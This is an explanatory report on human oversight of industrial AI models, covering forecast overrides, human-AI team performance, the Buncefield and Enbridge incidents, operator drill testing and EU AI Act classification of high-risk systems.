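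Some overrides follow a pattern that has little to do with the individual case. The field experiment in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers constantly put off orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none. Incentives can also produce such patterns. At the large retailer mentioned above, overrides harmed performance when managers responded to pressure from stakeholders. An earlier study by Fildes of product managers at a multinational found that 92% of forecasters thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts. A production manager who gets the blame for shortages but not for surplus stock has a reason to raise every forecast.

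Fildes and colleagues suggest that forecasting software should ask for the reason for each adjustment, perhaps from a standard list. This could discourage adjustments based on a hunch, and it would let the company learn which reasons lead to improvements. The companies they studied could not do this. Three of the four systems had a notes field, but planners used it so irregularly that they couldn't explain their own past adjustments from it. Another approach, which Senoner and colleagues mention from earlier research, is to let people modify the algorithm or contribute their own forecast to it. This may make them more willing to use the result, but it improves accuracy only if their input does.

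Banning overrides would prevent poor adjustments, but it would also remove a protection against absurd output. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes pricing algorithms that ran without human supervision and listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at a penny. The penny prices cost many small vendors up to £100,000. A person would have noticed either mistake at once. Such errors are too rare to have much influence on the median effect of overrides, so a plant could reasonably let its planners override forecasts even if their routine adjustments add nothing.

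### Are people and AI better together than apart?

Whether overrides help also depends on how well people do the task without AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the gap between two averages in standard deviations). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

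The second comparison is demanding because the better performer is identified only in hindsight. A plant that has not tested its planners and its model separately doesn't know which one to trust. The average also combines opposite effects. The combination beat both people and the AI when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

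Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging whether to trust themselves or the AI, which means they have a higher h and a lower f, as defined above.

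Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove another form of the override condition. When the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never rejects an answer they both reached, the combination is more accurate than either alone only if the person is right more often than not when overruling the AI. The paper also examines seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and decided again. The combination was more accurate than either alone in three studies, the same three in which unaided clinicians were more accurate than the AI, though only slightly in one.

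In a study of knee scans, radiologists kept their own diagnosis over the AI's 440 times and were right only 202 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. In a study of bowel lesions, endoscopists kept their own diagnosis over the AI's 1,205 times and were right 954 times. Their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

Campagner and colleagues blame the failures on a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee study does not fit that explanation well, because its radiologists corrected the AI too readily. When the AI was right and they were initially wrong, they kept their own diagnosis 84% of the time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a similar finding by Agarwal and colleagues, whose radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

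Later evidence has not overturned the overall result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which might have meant that the disadvantage was disappearing. But in their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 mostly newer papers, people working with AI still did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. *AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI, not simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis is probably the better guide to a plant's forecasts.

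### Dividing the work

In most of these experiments, the AI and the person both made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. The alternative is to give each the part of the decision they do better. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, too few to show a clear effect. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations that divided the work performed better, but other differences between the experiments may explain this.

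Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car-parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool because they might have information it lacked. Based on the experiment, George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) proposes that merchants use their knowledge of the market to choose which products to stock, and that the algorithm distribute the stock among the stores.

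A steelworks could divide its energy forecast in a similar way. The planner would enter tomorrow's stoppages and any change in the scrap, and the model would calculate their effect on consumption. This uses the planner's knowledge without requiring a guess at total consumption. It also makes the planner less likely to correct for a stoppage the model has already counted, provided the screen shows what the model has taken into account.

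Software is also starting to take over the adjustments. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that revises a statistical forecast to account for events such as promotions. The agent may make only certain kinds of changes and must support each one with evidence. A planner reviewing a change can therefore check, for example, whether a promotion is going ahead, which is easier than judging whether the final number looks right.

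## What does an operator need to intervene in time, and how can a plant test it?

Spotting a wrong prediction or a real fault is useful only if the operator can act before the damage happens. The operator needs evidence that doesn't come from the model, the skill to interpret it, permission to act, a control that works, a safe state to move the process to, and enough time for all of this. A plant can test these conditions with drills and planted errors, but even several dozen flawless results are weaker evidence than they seem.

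### The overfilled tank at Buncefield

In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, England, and the vapour exploded. According to *Buncefield*, the report on the underlying causes by the British regulators in the COMAH Competent Authority, the tank's level gauge got stuck at 3.05 a.m. while a pipeline was still filling the tank. All three control-room alarms depended on that gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch should have closed the valves at a higher level, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in position.

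Petrol began to spill at 5.37 a.m., two and a half hours after the gauge froze. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. The supervisors had plenty of time to intervene but almost nothing else they needed, much like an operator whose monitoring model has stopped tracking the process.

### Two lists of conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and that the person doing it needs four things. Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which an exhausted person may lack. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests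 their due weight.

On this account, a person with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so a plant can't fairly blame an operator whose stop button didn't work or who was given a false reading. The EDPS uses researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. People seem to notice when they are in this position. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one.

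In 2025 the EDPS adopted the four conditions but replaced self-control with agency, meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. The difference matters on a night shift, when an operator may have full authority to stop the compressor but be too tired to notice that it needs stopping. Another operator may be alert and know what to do, but expect a reprimand for doing it.

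EDPS also gives the organisation more of the responsibility: it should provide training, time for review, decent working conditions and freedom from penalties. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as weakening the four conditions, and they leave out competence because it mainly helps a person meet them. That makes sense in a definition, but a plant should consider time and competence separately because it can measure both. Neither list includes a safe state, without which a stop button is of little use.

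### Evidence that does not come from the model

The Buncefield supervisors could have noticed that the gauge was frozen if they had known how much petrol was arriving. But they couldn't see the flow rate in the pipeline filling the tank, or even whether it was running. It had been delivering 550 cubic metres an hour. At that rate, nearly 1,400 cubic metres, or almost a quarter of the tank's capacity, would have entered while the gauge showed no change. Nobody told the supervisors when the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

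The same comparison of flow and level would have exposed the closed valve at Milford Haven. Software can make this comparison automatically. Later versions of the Buncefield gauging system could raise an alarm when the level didn't match the filling data, but the depot had not upgraded.

A second display of the same readings would not have helped. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, process safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) require that no single failure can disable two safeguards that depend on a person. If the compressor's monitoring model and the operator's vibration trend use the same sensor, a loose sensor will mislead both. A technician's hand-held meter meets this requirement. The consultants also refuse to count on operators to correct situations they caused themselves, because the tiredness or misunderstanding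 behind the first mistake may still be there.

Operators also need to know how often an instrument has failed before. The Buncefield gauge had stuck 14 times in little more than three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. They did not always log the fault, so the operations manager didn't know how unreliable the gauge was.

### Knowing what the readings mean

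In July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured near Marshall, Michigan. The control room received low-pressure alarms, but staff attributed them to column separation, a gap of vapour inside the pipe. Canada's National Energy Board found that staff misread a series of alarms over 17 hours and tried to restart the line twice. They learned of the rupture from a telephone call. US investigators cited inadequate training, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB*, and found that staff had failed to follow their own shutdown procedures through three shifts.

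Operators' skills can also fade when software controls the process. Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023) describes an experiment at Lamar University in Texas on advanced process control, software that makes many of the adjustments operators used to make. Engineering students spent about three weeks learning to run a simulated debutaniser, the type of column that flooded at Milford Haven. After a week with the software in control, they had lost about 10% of their skill. After two weeks, their accuracy had dropped from 60% to about 30%, where it stayed however long the software remained on.

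Dave Strobhar, whose Center for Operator Performance commissioned the experiment, expects trained operators to do better than the students but to show the same pattern, though this is untested. *Nachhaltiger Kompetenzerhalt für Nicht-Routine-Situationen in digitalisierten Arbeitsumgebungen*, a German study of chemical and pharmaceutical workplaces, notes that most research on skill decay comes from fields such as aviation and the military, and that empirical studies of its extent in production are lacking. The experiment's result also applies more directly to software that runs the process than to software that only gives advice.

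Some plants switch the software off for a week at a time so that operators can practise. Strobhar calls this very expensive training because the plant loses the software's savings that week. He thinks an hour of practice in a shift might work better. This resembles Bainbridge's advice, but Strobhar has no data on the best interval. If most of the skill loss occurs within two weeks, annual practice will leave operators well below their best for most of the year.

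Simulators allow practice without disturbing production. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) compared practice, testing and mental rehearsal as refreshers for a simulated process task. Chemical Processing's *Military Training Technique Improves Operator Performance* reports on diagnosis training in which operators rank actions or information needs at key decision points, then compare their rankings with experts'. On an ethylene plant simulator, operators trained this way finished scenarios sooner and were 26% better at identifying the root cause.

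### Permission, pressure and fatigue

Enbridge had a rule that should have ended the misdiagnosis early. Staff had to stop pumping if they couldn't explain an abnormal condition within ten minutes. The company had introduced the limit after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when its control room also suspected column separation and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. The Tyee (2012) reports that a regional manager who knew this history still permitted another restart in 2010. A time limit keeps operators from acting too long on a wrong diagnosis only if managers can't waive it during an upset.

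Staff often feel pressure to keep producing without an explicit order. At Buncefield, they gave priority to the pipeline that overfilled the tank because they feared the company would face a financial penalty if they slowed it. EDPS describes a study in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending tended to put their employer's interests above fairness, whether or not the employer had stated those interests. Operators may therefore hesitate to cut output even if their plant manager has never told anyone to ignore a warning.

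Managers sometimes openly discourage staff from overriding an algorithm. Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. Staff had the authority to change its results, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

Paperwork can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after an override may accept an output they know is wrong if they don't think they can justify rejecting it. This complicates the earlier suggestion that planners should record a reason for every adjustment. Planners have time to write one for a forecast, but in a control room it is safer to let the operator act first and explain after the shift. It is also safer to review some accepted recommendations, so that agreeing isn't always easier.

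Staffing affects whether anyone is alert enough to use their authority. The Buncefield supervisors worked five 12-hour shifts in a row with no fixed breaks, and overtime sometimes brought their week to 84 hours. They resisted the hiring of another supervisor because they would have lost overtime pay, so management could not rely on them to report that the workload was too high. On the night of the accident, they were apparently confused about which pipeline was filling which tank, after poor handovers and with several windows stacked on a single screen.

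Too little work can also be a problem. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects self-control with stimulating tasks and autonomy, since few people can concentrate for long when nothing happens. That is a reason to give the person watching the compressor other useful work, but not so much that it delays their response to a warning.

### A control that works and a safe place to go

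The Buncefield screen showed a red emergency stop button that should have closed the valves on all the tanks. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know that. To stop the pipeline, they would have had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site. Sterz and colleagues call a control like this a pseudo-option, because it only seems to give the person influence. Even if the button had worked, the valves might have taken several minutes to close, and the plant has to count that time as part of the response.

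If the operator switches off the compressor's monitoring model, the compressor keeps running and the bearing keeps wearing out. To intervene, the operator has to move the equipment to a safe state, one in which it can stay without causing harm. A full stop is safe for the compressor alone, but the plant may need it to keep running at reduced load, because suddenly cutting off the gas flow to the reactor could create a second problem there. Engineers need to define the safe state beforehand, separately for start-up, normal production and shutdown, because an operator who has to work it out during an emergency will probably hesitate or choose badly.

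### A time budget for the compressor

Suppose the compressor now has an oil leak, and the model's warning comes 12 minutes before the bearing is damaged instead of eight hours before. Honeywell reported an average lead time of 12 minutes from Port Arthur, although its warnings came before an alarm rather than before damage.

| Step | Minutes needed | Minutes since warning |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the warning | 2 | 2 |
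| Diagnose the fault from the trends | 5 | 7 |
| Have a technician check the machine | 2 | 9 |
| Unload the compressor | 2 | 11 |

This leaves one minute to spare. If competing alarms add two minutes, the operator finishes at minute 13, one minute after the damage.

The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes that each step always takes the same time. Suppose 11 minutes is the average, and the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two minutes. About 31% of responses would then come too late on a quiet night, and 69% with the competing alarms. To keep late responses below 10% on the quiet night, the plant would need about 13.6 minutes of warning. Response times in the formaldehyde experiments varied much more than this, so a plant should measure its slow responses as well as its average.

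Safety engineers allow far wider margins. Bridges and colleagues usually want the response to take no more than half the time between the first deviation and the accident. They also want to allow more than ten minutes for a response that involves checks in the field, and more than five for one from the control room alone. With 12 minutes of warning, the response could take no more than six, so the compressor response fails. An 11-minute response would need at least 22 minutes. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009) similarly assumes that operators will succeed 90% of the time only if they have more than 20 minutes, clear indications, proper training and relief during breaks. Both are consultants' rules of thumb rather than experimental findings, but they allow time for the confusion that a list of steps omits.

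The plant could gain time by having operators act before they investigate. An operator who unloads the compressor as soon as they notice the warning finishes at minute 4, or minute 6 with competing alarms. If the warning was false, the plant loses perhaps a quarter of an hour of partial production. Bridges and colleagues recommend a troubleshooting guide that opens on the control screen with one click and puts immediate action first and deciding whether the alarm is real second. This order suits actions that cost little and are easy to reverse. It suits a full shutdown much less, and it would become expensive if the model gave many false warnings.

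### When an automatic safeguard has to take over

A person should not be the last protection if a late response could injure someone and the plant can't show that even its slow responses finish in time. The oil leak would be such a case if a bearing failure could release gas, and the plant would then need an automatic trip. Salgado-Criado likewise sees automation as particularly beneficial for urgent responses.

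The operator's response must also be reliable. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, distinguishes alarms by how much the safety case relies on them. If the operator's response has to reduce the risk of a major accident by a factor of more than ten, HSE treats the alarm and the response together as a safety instrumented system, a category that also covers automatic protection, and expects the plant to meet the same standard. The plant then has to show that the response is reliable enough, which takes hundreds of drills, as shown below.

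The trip should act on a direct measurement, such as low oil pressure, not on the model's prediction. Fewer than 2% of the compressor model's warnings are real, so a trip connected to the model would usually stop a healthy machine. The existing vibration trip might be too slow if an oil leak damages the bearing before vibration reaches 11 millimetres per second. An engineer would have to check this for each type of fault the model covers.

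Where only production is at stake, the case for relying on a person to respond is stronger. Bridges and colleagues value human responses because people can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. Automatic protection still needs human attention, as the missing padlock at Buncefield shows, because somebody has to test the trip and leave it in working order afterwards.

### Testing the whole response

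HSE's definition of a safety alarm covers the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment that carries out that response. A test should cover all four. The stop button at Buncefield was a picture on a screen, which a classroom quiz would not have revealed. In a full drill, the operator receives a warning, diagnoses it, calls a technician who walks to the machine, and operates the control on a simulator or during a planned stop.

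Some of the advice in these drills has to be wrong. Spain's AI supervisory agency, in guidance that is not legally binding, proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs (AESIA (2025) would have the supplier build it and the plant use it for acceptance tests and training). For the compressor, a fair test would mix four kinds of case:

- a warning with a real fault
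- a warning with healthy readings
- a fault without a warning
- normal running without a warning

The test needs faults without a warning to show whether operators still check the readings when they aren't alerted. It also needs warnings that accompany real faults, because otherwise an operator who rejected every warning would get a perfect score.

The plant should then report separately the two rates that determine whether overrides help: the share of the model's errors that operators correct (the catch rate) and the share of its correct outputs that they reject (the needless override rate). A single accuracy figure would not show whether a team caught every error only because it rejected every output.

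A plant should time operators' responses from the first sign of trouble until the process reaches its safe state, because AI advice in the formaldehyde experiments sometimes sped up people's first step much more than their correction. Results from a weekday morning with two people in the control room are weak evidence of how one person would perform on a night shift. Bridges and colleagues would train every operator who might have to respond, including those who cover for illness and holidays, and require drill records showing statistically that they can finish in time. They would typically audit the arrangements after a year and then every five years. A plant whose model changes every few months should test more often.

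Simulators can make such drills fairly realistic. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes tests in which the Center for Operator Performance put working operators on a detailed ethylene simulator and measured both their performance and the plant's. According to BIC Magazine's *Abnormal situation response*, Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi is developing a simulated control room with money from the US pipeline regulator, partly to address the assumption that operators will respond as planned. However, operators in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong, so their catch rate there is probably a best case that they won't match after months of uneventful operation.

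Logs from normal operation help fill this gap. AESIA recommends recording what the system proposed and what the person finally did. To judge either, the plant also needs to record what turned out to be true, such as what the technician found when the bearing was open. In a sample of cases that aren't urgent, the plant can also have operators record their own diagnosis before they see the model's, as EDPS suggests. This shows how well they diagnose unaided, and how often the model changes their minds for better or worse. A log of opened screens is weaker evidence, as Manzey's experiment showed.

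### How many planted errors are enough?

If operators catch all 60 errors in a series of drills, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. Operators who miss one error in 20 on average would have a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046).

If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all of n independent errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score cannot rule out. For larger tests, this rate is about 3/n.

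| Planted errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

About 30 drills without a failure are enough to support the usual planning assumption that operators fail one time in ten. Supporting a failure rate of one in a hundred takes about 300 drills. At half an hour each, that is 150 hours, or seven and a half hours for each of 20 operators. A plant could run these 300 drills over a year, but not every time it updates the model.

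Even a few misses make the range of plausible miss rates much wider. If operators miss three of the 60 errors, the measured miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 12%.

The pooled figure is also a poor guide to any individual operator's miss rate. If 12 operators each face five errors and catch them all, any one of them could still have a true miss rate of 45%. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. Sixty versions of the same false bearing warning mainly test whether operators recognise that warning, especially once they have discussed it with each other. A smaller set of varied errors, drawn from mistakes the model has actually made, is more informative than many copies of one error.

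### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Plants can easily count overrides, but a low rate does not by itself show that the model is good or that operators trust it appropriately. Operators at three plants could each override 20 of every 1,000 recommendations, even if the plants differ in model quality and in how appropriately operators trust the model.

| Plant | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Correct ones rejected | Total overrides |
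|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 100 | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

All three plants have an override rate of 2%, but plant A has perfect oversight, plant B lets 89 errors through, and plant C would do better without any overrides. Only a comparison with what actually happened can distinguish them.

EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. EDPS reasonably asks whether the officers were judging independently, but the figure alone doesn't show whether they were. The same figure would be plainly bad for the compressor, because only about one of its 51 warnings per 1,000 shifts is real. Operators who followed 95% of them would cut production for at least 47 false warnings.

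A high override rate doesn't prove vigilance. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed oversight jobs may override outputs just to feel needed. A sudden change in the rate is worth investigating, but a target rate would give operators reasons unrelated to the process for overriding or accepting outputs.

### Planting errors in a running plant

Testing operators during normal work avoids the main weakness of a simulator, which is that operators know when to be on their guard. The EDPS recommends the example of Threat Image Projection in airport security, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and gives screeners immediate feedback on whether they caught them. This keeps screeners attentive and measures their performance.

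AESIA takes the opposite view for high-risk AI systems and would allow forced errors only in test environments, since a planted error in live operation could cause a real one. The different consequences make the two positions easier to reconcile. A fictional threat delays a bag slightly, and the software can reveal it before anything else happens, whereas an operator who believes a planted warning changes the load on a real compressor.

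Suppose a plant tests its operators by inserting 60 false compressor warnings over 1,000 shifts, and they wrongly follow one in ten by cutting the load for a 12-hour night. If each cut loses 3.6 hours of production, the plant loses 21.6 hours in total. The test also more than doubles the number of false warnings, when operators already have good reason to ignore most warnings. More seriously, an operator who knows that some warnings are tests may take a real one for a test. Testing with a missed fault would be worse still, because the plant would have to hide a genuine warning from the person responsible for the machine.

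Visual inspection is better suited to live tests. A supervisor can put a marked defective circuit board on the line and see whether the inspector rejects it. If the inspector misses it, a colleague can remove it before packing. The test uses one board and takes a few seconds, which is practical as long as someone always accounts for the board afterwards.

In the control room, the plant can get some of the same benefit by replaying recent data on a console that isn't connected to the controls. An operator who isn't responsible for the process at the time works through the readings, some with altered advice, and the plant compares the operator's decisions with what technicians later found. The operator knows it is an exercise but not which warnings are wrong.

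## When does EU law require human oversight of a production system?

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, and most forecasting and monitoring models in an ordinary factory are not high-risk. A model can be high-risk if it is part of equipment that needs outside safety assessment and people could get hurt when it fails. It can also be high-risk if it protects a critical supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or if it evaluates individual workers. These oversight duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for parts of regulated products.

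The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It covers software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A model trained on vibration data fits this definition. A trip switch that cuts the power whenever vibration reaches 11 millimetres per second follows a fixed rule, so it is almost certainly not an AI system.

Before an AI system goes on the market, its provider (the company that develops it or supplies it under its own name) has to decide whether it is high-risk. This depends on the system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, technical documents and sales material. The main guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), under which a provider can't avoid high-risk status by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its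 marketing promotes them.

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the software vendor Secure Privacy, but does not appear to have done so by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

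### Parts of regulated products

Annex I of the Act lists EU product safety laws, including those on machinery, lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one. Second, the law must require a third-party assessment of the product before sale, usually by an independent testing organisation called a notified body. Software sold separately, as an add-on or a remote service, can also qualify.

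A system is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which the Act calls a safety function. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended.

The European Commission's draft gives several industrial examples of systems with safety functions. Some act by themselves, such as one that stops a robot when a person enters its cell, one that monitors gas concentrations and triggers a shutdown, and one that predicts runaway pressure and triggers protective measures. Others only monitor, such as one that detects wear in parts whose failure could harm people or property. The compressor model does something similar. A monitoring model can therefore have a safety function even if it leaves every action to the operator.

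The Commission's example of danger through failure is software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The software is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if an error could lead to carbon monoxide or a fire. Missed faults, false alarms, late outputs and a gradual loss of accuracy can all count as failures. The danger must be more than theoretical, and purely financial loss is not enough. A forecasting model is therefore not a safety component just because an error could leave a plant with surplus stock, nor is an energy scheduling system just because it could run a furnace batch in an expensive hour.

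The requirement for third-party assessment excludes a lot of simple equipment that manufacturers may assess themselves, but the Commission interprets the requirement broadly. Some product laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it follows official standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. In the Commission's view, AI in such a product can still be high-risk, because the law has singled the product out for closer scrutiny. The manufacturer's choice of how to prove compliance doesn't change the classification.

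### What changed in July 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), amended the AI Act on 8 July. The original Act did not define a safety function, and legislators feared that this would make too many systems high-risk. Under the new definition, a safety function must be intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The definition closely matches the Commission's draft from seven weeks earlier, so it changes little for providers already following that draft.

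The amended Act also excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. In a plant, this should cover most production scheduling and energy forecasting, as well as inspection for cosmetic defects. The exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger health and safety. Software that adjusts a reactor's temperature to raise output could therefore be a safety component if a wrong setting might cause an explosion.

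Damage to equipment is harder to classify. The definition of a safety component refers to danger to persons or property, but the exception to the new exclusion refers only to health and safety. On a literal reading, an optimisation system that could wreck a machine without hurting anyone stays excluded. This matters for maintenance models because almost any fault they miss can damage equipment. The courts have not yet had a chance to settle the point.

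The legal status of AI systems that inspect safety-critical parts is also uncertain. A camera system that checks brake discs is part of the inspection line, not the disc, so it is hard to call it a safety component of the disc, even though a missed crack could injure a driver. But its provider can't rely on the new exclusion, which covers only non-safety aspects of quality control.

The largest change for factories is that the regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to products in Section A, such as pressure equipment, but little of the Act applies to products in Section B beyond the rule that classifies them. A system that stops a robot when a person enters its cell may still be high-risk, but its manufacturer's corresponding duties will come from the Machinery Regulation, which the Commission has to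 amend.

Those amendments have to reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including human oversight, and the provider's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The amendments do not have to reflect Article 26, which sets out what deployers must do. A plant that uses a machine with high-risk AI may therefore have fewer AI-specific duties than one that uses pressure equipment with high-risk AI, even if the danger to staff is the same.

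The Commission also has to adopt separate acts to relax requirements for Section A products where product law already gives equal or better protection. These acts could limit the design requirements for human oversight, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. The regulation sets the following dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to adopt the acts relaxing duplicate requirements |
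| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for products under Annex I, Section A; the new machinery requirements must apply by this date |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

For machinery, the regulation sets only the date by which the requirements must apply, with no separate deadline for adoption. Under the original Act, the duties would have started in August 2026 and August 2027. Legislators postponed them mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

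Many existing systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant starting date, the high-risk duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. One sale before that date exempts the whole type and model. A plant could therefore buy a monitoring model in 2029 and have no oversight duty under the Act, because the supplier sold the first copy in 2027. The draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, but the July regulation replaced that date.

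For a monitoring model, a lot depends on what counts as a significant change. A new type of model that controls equipment as well as giving warnings would presumably qualify. Retraining on new plant data, which many suppliers do routinely, is a less clear case.

### Supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity

Annex III lists uses in eight areas, and manufacturing is not one of them. The two areas that matter most to production companies are critical infrastructure and employment.

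The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* summarises three conditions that an infrastructure system must meet to be high-risk under the draft guidelines. The system must be a safety component. It must help run one of the listed services, which are road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heat and power supplies. The authorities must also have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same model can therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another. An operator doesn't have to tell its supplier about the designation and can instead ask for a system that meets the high-risk requirements.

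A steelworks that forecasts its own electricity use is a customer of the grid, so this entry does not cover its model. The entry might apply if the steelworks also fed waste heat into a town's heating network and the authorities had designated it as a critical entity, but it would only cover AI that protects the heat supply.

The Commission also defines a safety component more narrowly for infrastructure than for products. The system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. Software that only informs, organises or optimises does not qualify, nor does software used solely for cybersecurity.

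### Having a person decide does not remove high-risk status

According to the European Commission, an Annex III system can be high-risk even if a person always makes the decision. Having a person involved doesn't change what the system is for, and human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so providers can't use it to avoid that status.

The Act does exempt Annex III systems with a sufficiently limited task. The exemption covers four cases:

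- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
- improving the result of work a person has already completed
- detecting departures from past patterns of decisions, with proper human review
- preparing for an assessment, for example by searching or indexing information

How people use the system can help show that one of these cases applies. General information for an operator may count as preparation, but a specific recommendation such as "Reduce the compressor's load to 70%" does not, so the exemption would not cover it. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to be of little use for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a gas or water supply does more than a limited task.

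This exemption does not apply to safety components under Annex I. Under that annex, too, a system can count as a safety component because of its purpose or the consequences of its failure, even if an operator carries out every action.

### Supporting a decision or enriching it?

The European Commission's infrastructure examples give the operator's role more weight than this principle suggests. The *Critical Infrastructure* page of the Commission's online help desk for the Act lists examples as "in scope" or "out of scope". Five of them resemble the forecasting and monitoring models that plants use.

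| System | High-risk? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting maintenance needs on gas pipelines | No | It does not directly control safety functions, and other safety systems keep working independently |
| Forecasting energy demand to optimise a grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warning a grid control centre of likely outages | No | It is one precaution among several, and a false warning causes no outage |
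| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | None beyond the link to critical functions |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | It only enriches the operator's decision |

The last two entries describe almost the same system. Suppose a model flags an unusual pattern in a grid's frequency, and an operator has to decide whether to disconnect a factory to keep the grid stable. The model would be high-risk under one entry because it supports a decision about grid stability, but not under the other because the operator checks the anomaly before acting, so the model enriches a human decision.

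Timing does not reliably separate the two entries. The out-of-scope entry mentions using the results for future improvements to the grid, and analysing last month's data clearly differs from issuing a live warning. But the entry also covers anomalies that an operator checks while running the grid, and the outage warnings are live as well. The type of decision doesn't separate the entries either, because an operator may respond to an outage warning by switching loads, and load distribution is one of the critical functions in the high-risk entry.

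A more useful test is whether something else would prevent the harm if the model failed. This test fits the pipeline model, the demand forecast and the outage warnings, which all have other safeguards. It would make the anomaly detector high-risk where operators depend on it to keep the grid stable, but not where separate protection would act in time.

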